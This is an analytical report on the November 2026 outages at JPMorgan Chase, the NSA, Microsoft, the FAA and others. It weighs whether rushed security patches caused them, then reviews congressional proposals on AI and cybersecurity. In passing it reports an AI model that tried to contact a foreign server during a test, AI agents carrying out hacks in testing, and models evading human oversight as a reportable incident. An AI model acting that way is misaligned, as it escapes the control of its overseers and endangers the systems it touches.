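Patching could have led to the outage that Chase's spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, attributed to a "software bug in an on-premise hardware system." The bug might have been in a patch that the bank had just installed, or it might have been an older bug that a patch exposed, much as an ordinary update exposed an old mismatch in CrowdStrike's software in 2024. Or the bug might appear only under heavy load, which could have resulted from Chase having too many machines out of service for patching. The word "hardware" doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because storage and network equipment runs built-in software that also needs patches. In each case, Evangelisti would have given the immediate cause and the executives the underlying one.

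The accounts fit together less well on the number of patches. Evangelisti described one bug in one system, whereas the congressional official whom Stein quoted described "a lot of patches all at once". These descriptions are compatible, since an overworked team could let a single bad patch through. But many patches at once would more naturally cause trouble in several places.

The phrase "not cyber-related" is harder to interpret. If "cyber-related" covers anything to do with cybersecurity, including a failed security patch, then Evangelisti contradicted any executive who blamed such a patch for Chase's outage. More likely, he meant only that nobody had attacked the bank. Customers that day mainly wanted to know whether someone had broken in, and Bussewitz and Sweet paraphrased the bank as denying a cyberattack. But if a security patch was involved, the phrase was a poor choice, since many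 people would take it to mean that security had nothing to do with the outage.

Evangelisti also said the problem was "not a systemic issue", meaning that other banks' own systems were working. The problem could still have an industry-wide cause, because every large bank could be under the same pressure to patch and only one might have an outage on a given Monday.

The timing fits a patch reasonably well. Banks often change their systems at weekends, when fewer customers use them, and 14 and 15 November was the first weekend after Microsoft's November release. A patch installed that weekend might well fail under the first full load on Monday. But any other change made that weekend might fail in the same way, and an old bug might appear only under the load of a busy afternoon.

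The on-the-record support for the claim that a patch caused Chase's outage comes from outside the bank. Senator Warner's spokesperson linked botched patches to the "banking outages", and Brian Moynihan of Bank of America blamed recent banking glitches on patching. If a patch did cause the outage, the private and public accounts most likely explain the same event at different levels, but the evidence for a patch is only modest.

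### The NSA

In its public statement, the NSA wrote that it had experienced "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", but it did not give a cause. In Stein's story, however, the agency says the maintenance was responsible.

Installing patches is a normal part of maintenance, so the agency may simply not have mentioned them. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed patches to PHP the same day. On this point, the agency's explanation omits part of the private account but doesn't contradict it, and there is fairly good evidence for a patch.

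The two accounts are harder to reconcile on urgency. "Scheduled" is the easier word to explain, because an urgent patch can be installed during scheduled maintenance. If an agency takes part of its network down for maintenance one night a month, and a critical patch arrives a week before that night, staff will probably add the patch to the planned work.

The public description of the work as "routine" is harder to reconcile with the private account, which suggests that the NSA was installing PHP's October fixes along with a great many others. PHP's fixes were an emergency release, and few engineers would call that work routine.

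The private account may be less accurate here than the public explanations. The congressional official spoke of pressure "to patch right away", which fits poorly with the 27 days between the PHP fixes and NSANet's failure. The official may have been describing the banks, or patching in general. In that case, the NSA could have accurately told Congress that a patch had caused its outage, and the idea of a rush could have come from someone else.

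### Microsoft

In its final report of 20 November, which replaced a preliminary one, Microsoft said the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 11:20 on Thursday morning to 11:10 on Friday morning, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft formally closed the incident late Friday night.

The main cause was the bug in the July update to the gateway servers. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on the preliminary report, adds that the update was a fix for an earlier problem. It was therefore a patch, but neither article reports whether the earlier problem was a vulnerability. Microsoft wrote in the final report that the defect was "not present in the standard Windows deployment", so it did not come from the code that ordinary customers installed in July, the month of Microsoft's first very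 large security release.

Even if the July fix was a security patch, Microsoft did not rush it out. The company told customers that the update had gone through its "safe deployment" process and taken several weeks to reach all the servers.

The slow recovery is further evidence that a hasty November patch didn't cause the outage, because Microsoft can normally undo a recent change quickly. This time engineers had to write a new patch to restore the old code, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). Writing and installing it took roughly 15 hours, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026).

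The November patches could still have played a smaller part. If Microsoft's preliminary and final reports are both right about the missing server capacity, planned maintenance was under way on 11 November, the day after the patches came out. Microsoft may have been installing them, though this is a guess from the dates. Microsoft also wrote that the service could normally have handled the lost capacity, the extra Teams traffic and the daily peak together, so the patches would have helped expose the bug but would not have been the main cause.

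According to Microsoft, a patch caused the outage, but the patch was four months old and had gone out slowly. If the private account was meant to cover Microsoft, the two explanations conflict over whether the patching was rushed.

### The nationwide ground stop

The early report of a network update by CBS News left room for a patch, because an update can be almost any change.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, gave a much fuller explanation to a House subcommittee on 1 December. According to Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians first tried and failed to install the new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, then returned on 13 November. The router still did not work properly with the network because its fibre-optic line had a flaw. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off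 a cascade on a backup copper line. The resulting flood of signals spread across the network and disrupted the control centres.

Bedford also said that the contractor accidentally set off the ground stop while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*).

L3Harris, the contractor, had published its own explanation the night before. It blamed an "incompatibility" between two types of router, which it said it had identified with the FAA and its hardware suppliers. Bedford's and L3Harris's accounts could both be true, because forcing an installation through could have brought two incompatible routers into contact. But they place the blame differently, with Bedford stressing what a technician did and L3Harris stressing how the equipment behaved. L3Harris also pointed out that it had completed similar upgrades at thousands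 of sites.

The incompatibility may also explain the conflicting reports of the router's age, if a new router was sending messages that an old one could not handle.

Neither Bedford nor L3Harris named a security patch as a cause of the outage. The technician was installing equipment, and the first attempt came almost three weeks before Microsoft's November release. L3Harris has since asked the router's maker to change its software as part of the remedy.

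If the bankers or the NSA told Congress that rushed patches had stopped the flights, the FAA's findings contradict them. They were probably not talking about the FAA. Mullin's remark to CNBC on 17 November, that organisations were "pushing new technology on top of really old computer systems", fits the ground stop much better than the private account does.

### Apple, United and Workday

Apple's outage lasted nearly four hours, and the company ruled out a cyberattack (Kanchwala, in *Apple Outage*). Apple first blamed an internal update, and no known report after 18 November gives a fuller explanation.

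Apple was a member of Project Glasswing, so it had early access to Mythos and probably had its own flaws to repair. This makes a security patch somewhat more plausible than at a company without such access. But Apple changes its online services all the time, and most of those changes are unrelated to vulnerabilities. There is also no sign that the bankers or the NSA knew what Apple had been installing.

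United described only a "technology issue", which a patch, a failed disk or an overloaded database could have caused. The outage happened in a week that fits Stein's phrase, but there is no other known link to the private account.

There is even less to compare for Workday, because Parekh does not describe the fault. If his date of 13 November is right, the outage was also too early to be one of "this week's" failures.

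### Reasons to leave patches out of a public statement

If patches did cause some of these outages, the organisations might have had several reasons not to say so in public:

- **Unfixed flaws.** Naming a patch tells attackers which software an organisation runs. The danger is greatest after a failed installation, because the quickest way to restore service is often to remove the patch, and that reopens the flaw.
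- **Liability.** Customers and regulators could use an admission that staff had skipped tests. A company might also hesitate to blame a supplier's patch before the two had agreed on what went wrong.
- **Embarrassment.** Breaking a system while trying to protect it looks careless. It would be especially awkward for JPMorganChase, whose technology leaders had published advice on patching two weeks earlier.
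- **An unfinished inquiry.** Microsoft changed its explanation within two days, and the FAA took 18 days to give Congress a detailed account. On the day of an outage, "software bug" may be all that a spokesman can safely say.

The first two reasons apply much less to a private conversation with members of Congress, because attackers and customers' lawyers are not listening. An honest organisation could therefore mention patches in private and leave them out in public. But if the inquiry was unfinished and Chase did not yet know enough to blame a patch publicly, its executives also did not know enough to tell Congress that a patch was definitely the cause, though they could reasonably have said they suspected one.

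There is also a simpler possibility. An organisation whose outage had nothing to do with patches would have had no link to leave out.

### The seven outages compared

The last column covers any patch, whether or not it repaired a vulnerability.

| Outage | Public explanation | Relation to the private account | Evidence for a patch as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug, "not cyber-related" (16 November) | Probably a difference of level; a contradiction if "cyber-related" includes security patches | Modest: supporting remarks from outside the bank, and timing that fits |
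| NSA | Trouble during "scheduled routine maintenance" (17 November) | Omission of the patches; some conflict over urgency | Fairly strong for a patch, weak for a rush |
| Microsoft | Bug in a July fix, exposed by lost capacity and heavy traffic (20 November) | Probably outside the account; otherwise a contradiction over haste | Strong, but not known to be a security patch |
| FAA | Forced installation of a new router on a flawed line (1 December) | Probably outside the account; otherwise a contradiction | Very weak: detailed findings point to new equipment |
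| Apple | Internal update (17 November) | Possible omission, if the account covers Apple | Weak: the purpose of the update is unknown |
| United | "Technology issue" (16 November) | Possible omission, if the account covers United | None known |
| Workday | Not a hack, according to Parekh only | Too little detail to compare | None known |

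## What members of Congress and the banks asked for afterwards

By early December, Microsoft and the FAA had explained their outages in detail, but Chase and the NSA had not. Members of Congress had put forward several proposals on AI and cybersecurity, some of them before November. Most would change how AI companies behave or how organisations find flaws, and few would require a bank or an intelligence agency to explain a failure.

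### The letter from Cantwell and Rounds

On 17 November, the day of the NSA outage, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs the task force. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Rounds, a Republican, chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

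The senators wanted this group to promote AI tools that find flaws, develop and test fixes, and block attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for the tools, and CISA would help get them to banks, hospitals, utilities and small businesses. The senators also wanted limits on the AI agents that do this work, because an agent that can repair a program can also put dangerous code into it. They proposed a "grand challenge" to show that AI can shorten the time between the discovery of a critical vulnerability and effective protection against it. NIST would measure how fast and how reliable the fixes were.

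*US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) presented the letter as following the outages, but the senators did not mention them. Their examples were the PHP flaws, unauthorised AI agents in bank accounts, cyberattacks in Japan, and a Chinese AI model that tried to contact a server in China during a test. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that they had made a similar appeal a month earlier. The letter is therefore not evidence of what anyone had told them about the outages, although they warned in it that testing and installing patches could disrupt essential services.

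The plan to measure reliability is the most relevant to November's failures. Clayton told Fox Business that after upgrades some systems "have to hand off to other systems" and that some of these handoffs had failed (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). A fix can pass every test in isolation and still cause a handoff to fail, so NIST would have to test fixes on connected systems. If the organisers rewarded speed alone, the challenge could make outages more likely.

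In their letter, the senators asked for a plan, not an explanation from Chase or the NSA, so the letter would not have produced a fuller account of the outages. Clayton had not commented on it by 18 November, and no public reply has emerged since.

### The House bill and a review board

On 18 November Stanciuc mentioned a new House bill prompted by how quickly AI finds flaws. It is probably the bipartisan bill that DiMolfetta (2026) described the same day in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. That bill would create the board, add safeguards for federal AI agents, and strengthen coordination between CISA and technology providers.

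A review board could have done more than any of the other proposals to explain the outages. The National Transportation Safety Board does similar work for plane crashes, investigating them and then publishing its findings. A review board could have asked Chase what it changed over the weekend before its outage, and compared the answer with the other organisations' records to test Representative Walkinshaw's claim that the outages were connected.

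The board would work only if it could demand records from private companies, since Chase would have little reason to volunteer them. It would also need the power to investigate failures that did not involve an attacker, since none of November's outages did. Much of what it learned about NSANet would probably remain classified, so Congress might get a fuller account than the public.

### Warner's call for disclosure

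Senator Warner wants a law requiring companies to disclose "AI vulnerabilities", Walsh reported on 19 November. The phrase could mean flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, or flaws in AI systems themselves. Warner's remarks on the outages were about flaws that AI finds in ordinary software, but a bill that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) published in July deals with flaws in AI systems. It lists attacks such as model theft and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from). It would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and enable testing of the most advanced models before their release.

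If Warner meant flaws that AI finds, the law would reveal little new about Microsoft, which already publishes a CVE entry for each flaw it fixes. It would reveal more about a bank that finds flaws in its own programs, because such flaws rarely appear in the public catalogue. With such a law, Congress could have seen how much repair work the banks faced in November, but not why Chase's service failed, because a list of flaws doesn't show which patches staff installed or what broke afterwards. To learn that, Congress would need a law that requires reports on outages and their causes.

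If he meant flaws in AI systems, disclosing them would not have helped explain the outages, because nobody has traced any outage to such a flaw.

### Reporting a flaw without helping attackers

The main objection to disclosure is that naming an unfixed flaw helps attackers find it. AI strengthens this objection because a model may be able to work out an attack from a short description.

The usual reply is that companies can report in confidence, publish later, or do both. Suppose a patch to a bank's database fails on Monday and staff remove it, which reopens the flaw. That day, the bank gives its regulator the full details but tells customers only that a security update went wrong, so attackers learn very little. A month later, with a working patch in place, it publishes the rest.

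The delay also has to protect other organisations that use the same database, because many companies take weeks to install an update. A bank that published as soon as its own servers were safe could expose those that had not yet updated.

The objection is much weaker when the flaw is already public. PHP had published its fixes almost four weeks before NSANet failed. If the NSA had said it was installing them, it would have revealed something about the software it used, but no new flaw. Clayton said on television anyway that the agency was installing them.

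The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June, would require AI companies to report certain dangerous incidents, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to the news site PYMNTS. The bill would protect the reports from public disclosure, and a company that failed to report could face fines of up to $2 million per violation, with each further day counting as a separate offence (PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act*).

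Moran's bill would not cover a bank's failed patch, but a similar duty to report outages would have given Congress a dated, written account from a named company. That is much stronger evidence than a remark in a private conversation. The public would have learned nothing from the account unless the law also set a date for publishing it. A government store of unfixed flaws would also attract attackers, and an unclassified CIA system had reportedly just been breached.

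### What banks already have to report

US banks already have to report serious outages, but only to their regulators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks such as Chase, issued this requirement jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Once a bank decides that it has had a sufficiently serious "computer-security incident", it has at most 36 hours to tell its main federal regulator and should do so sooner if it can, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

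Such an incident need not involve an attacker, despite the name. When the regulators adopted the rule in 2021, their examples included a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages for customers and employees.

If Chase decided at 2 p.m. on Monday 16 November that its trouble met this standard, it had until 2 a.m. on Wednesday to give notice. The Washington Sun published its story on Tuesday evening, so bank executives may have spoken to members of Congress before Chase had to notify its regulator. Neither Chase nor the OCC has said publicly whether the bank gave notice.

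The same rule requires companies that provide services to banks to warn those banks about any incident that seriously disrupts the services for four hours or more, or is likely to. Banks must also report suspected computer crimes, but that duty doesn't cover accidental outages.

None of the rules the OCC lists requires a bank to tell customers or Congress why a service failed. Even the regulator may not get an explanation straight away, because a bank can meet the 36-hour deadline before it knows the cause.

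A law requires the OCC to report to Congress on cybersecurity every year from 2021 to 2027. The OCC published its 2026 report in June, so the 2027 report, the last that the law requires, is the first that could cover the November outages. Because these reports describe supervision and threats in general, the 2027 report may not discuss Chase.

### CISA's staff and advice

Several of these proposals would give more work to CISA, which Senator Warren says has lost almost a third of its staff. Cantwell and Rounds want the agency to spread defensive AI tools across the economy, and the bipartisan bill would have it coordinate more closely with technology providers. Another of Warner's bills, the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, would require CISA to update the cybersecurity plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors within nine months and to send each plan to Congress.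 In a summary dated 10 June, the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) noted that some plans were more than ten years old. Even if Congress had passed the bill that day, the deadline would have fallen in March 2027, after the November outages.

On 18 November, members of both parties pressed Mullin about hiring, but he made no commitment. President Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir, to lead the agency, according to Nextgov. A new director could help, but would still need money and time to replace the lost staff.

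CISA's main advice on patching is still its June order to fix high-risk flaws first, which does not bind banks. CISA does not appear to have published separate advice on avoiding outages like those in November.

### The banks' complaint about cost

In press reports, bank executives complained mainly about cost. At an event in November, a few days after the Chase outage, JPMorganChase chief executive Jamie Dimon likened paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". The Financial Times reported the remark on 6 December, according to Wisevoter's *JPMorgan's Dimon Likens AI Protection to Arsonist's Extinguisher* (2026). The newspaper cited people familiar with the matter, according to CFi.CN's *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of the same story.

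Executives at two other large banks said they shared his resentment. One bank's chief executive said the bank had switched to cheaper models for almost everything except work on the security weaknesses that the leading AI companies had exposed.

Dimon's comparison is only partly fair, because an arsonist starts the fire, whereas AI models mostly found existing flaws, some of them in the banks' own software. But the models made those flaws much easier to find and exploit, and the banks have to pay for the repairs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that his company had taken steps that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", including delaying the release of Mythos. JPMorganChase benefited from that delay, since it had early access to the model through Project Glasswing.

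By August, Dimon was already trying to unite large companies around a common approach to AI risk, according to *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026). He therefore had reasons to complain before the outages, so his remark is not evidence that a patch caused the one at Chase.

The same coverage includes an estimate from Boston Consulting Group that replacing their encryption could cost banks $25 billion if hurried, against about $12 billion if done in an orderly way. These figures do not represent the cost of patching. Replacing the encryption became more urgent in late November, when the NSA warned of new threats to it.

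A House bill from September would address part of Dimon's complaint. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced by Representative Josh Gottheimer, would create a $100 million CISA pilot to give operators of critical infrastructure free access to the most advanced models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). That is a small sum for this purpose, since Bank of America alone may have spent more on patching in a single quarter. Free models would mainly help banks find flaws, but if the private account is right, banks struggled in November to test and install the fixes. The pilot could add to that work unless banks also used the models for testing.

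### Hearings and inquiries up to 6 December

The House subcommittee's hearing on 1 December, where the FAA's administrator explained the ground stop, revealed more about the outages than any other. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing on AI the next day, but it dealt with hacks that AI agents had carried out during testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Democrats promised investigations and new rules for AI companies from January, when they take control of the House.

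Lawmakers from both parties had already outlined rules for AI companies in the SAFE AI Act. The companies would have to publish and follow safety frameworks, disclose how much of their research AI was doing, and pay fines for violations. The rules would not have applied to a bank's outage.

Republicans at the hearing wanted to use existing laws first. Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed by then. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, called for more oversight by Congress and more action by agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.

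The argument was about AI agents, but it applies at least as well to the outages. A committee could ask Chase for a written explanation, or ask the OCC what the bank had reported, without passing a law. A hearing was enough to get a detailed account from the FAA. But a committee has to choose to ask, and it may keep the answers private.

| Proposal or inquiry | Status on 6 December | Would it have explained the outages? |
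|---|---|---|
| Cantwell and Rounds letter | No public reply from Clayton | No |
| Cyber and AI review board | Proposed | Possibly, if the board could examine failures without an attacker |
| Warner's disclosure law | Called for on 19 November; no published text | At most, the amount of repair work |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in June | No |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced in September | No |
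| SAFE AI Act | Outline published in November | No |
| House subcommittee hearing on the ground stop | Held on 1 December | Yes, for the FAA |
| House Oversight hearing on AI agents | Held on 2 December; Democrats promise investigations from January | No |

No regulator had publicly announced an inquiry into the Chase outage by 6 December, but bank examiners work in confidence, so one could already be under way. Any of the bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
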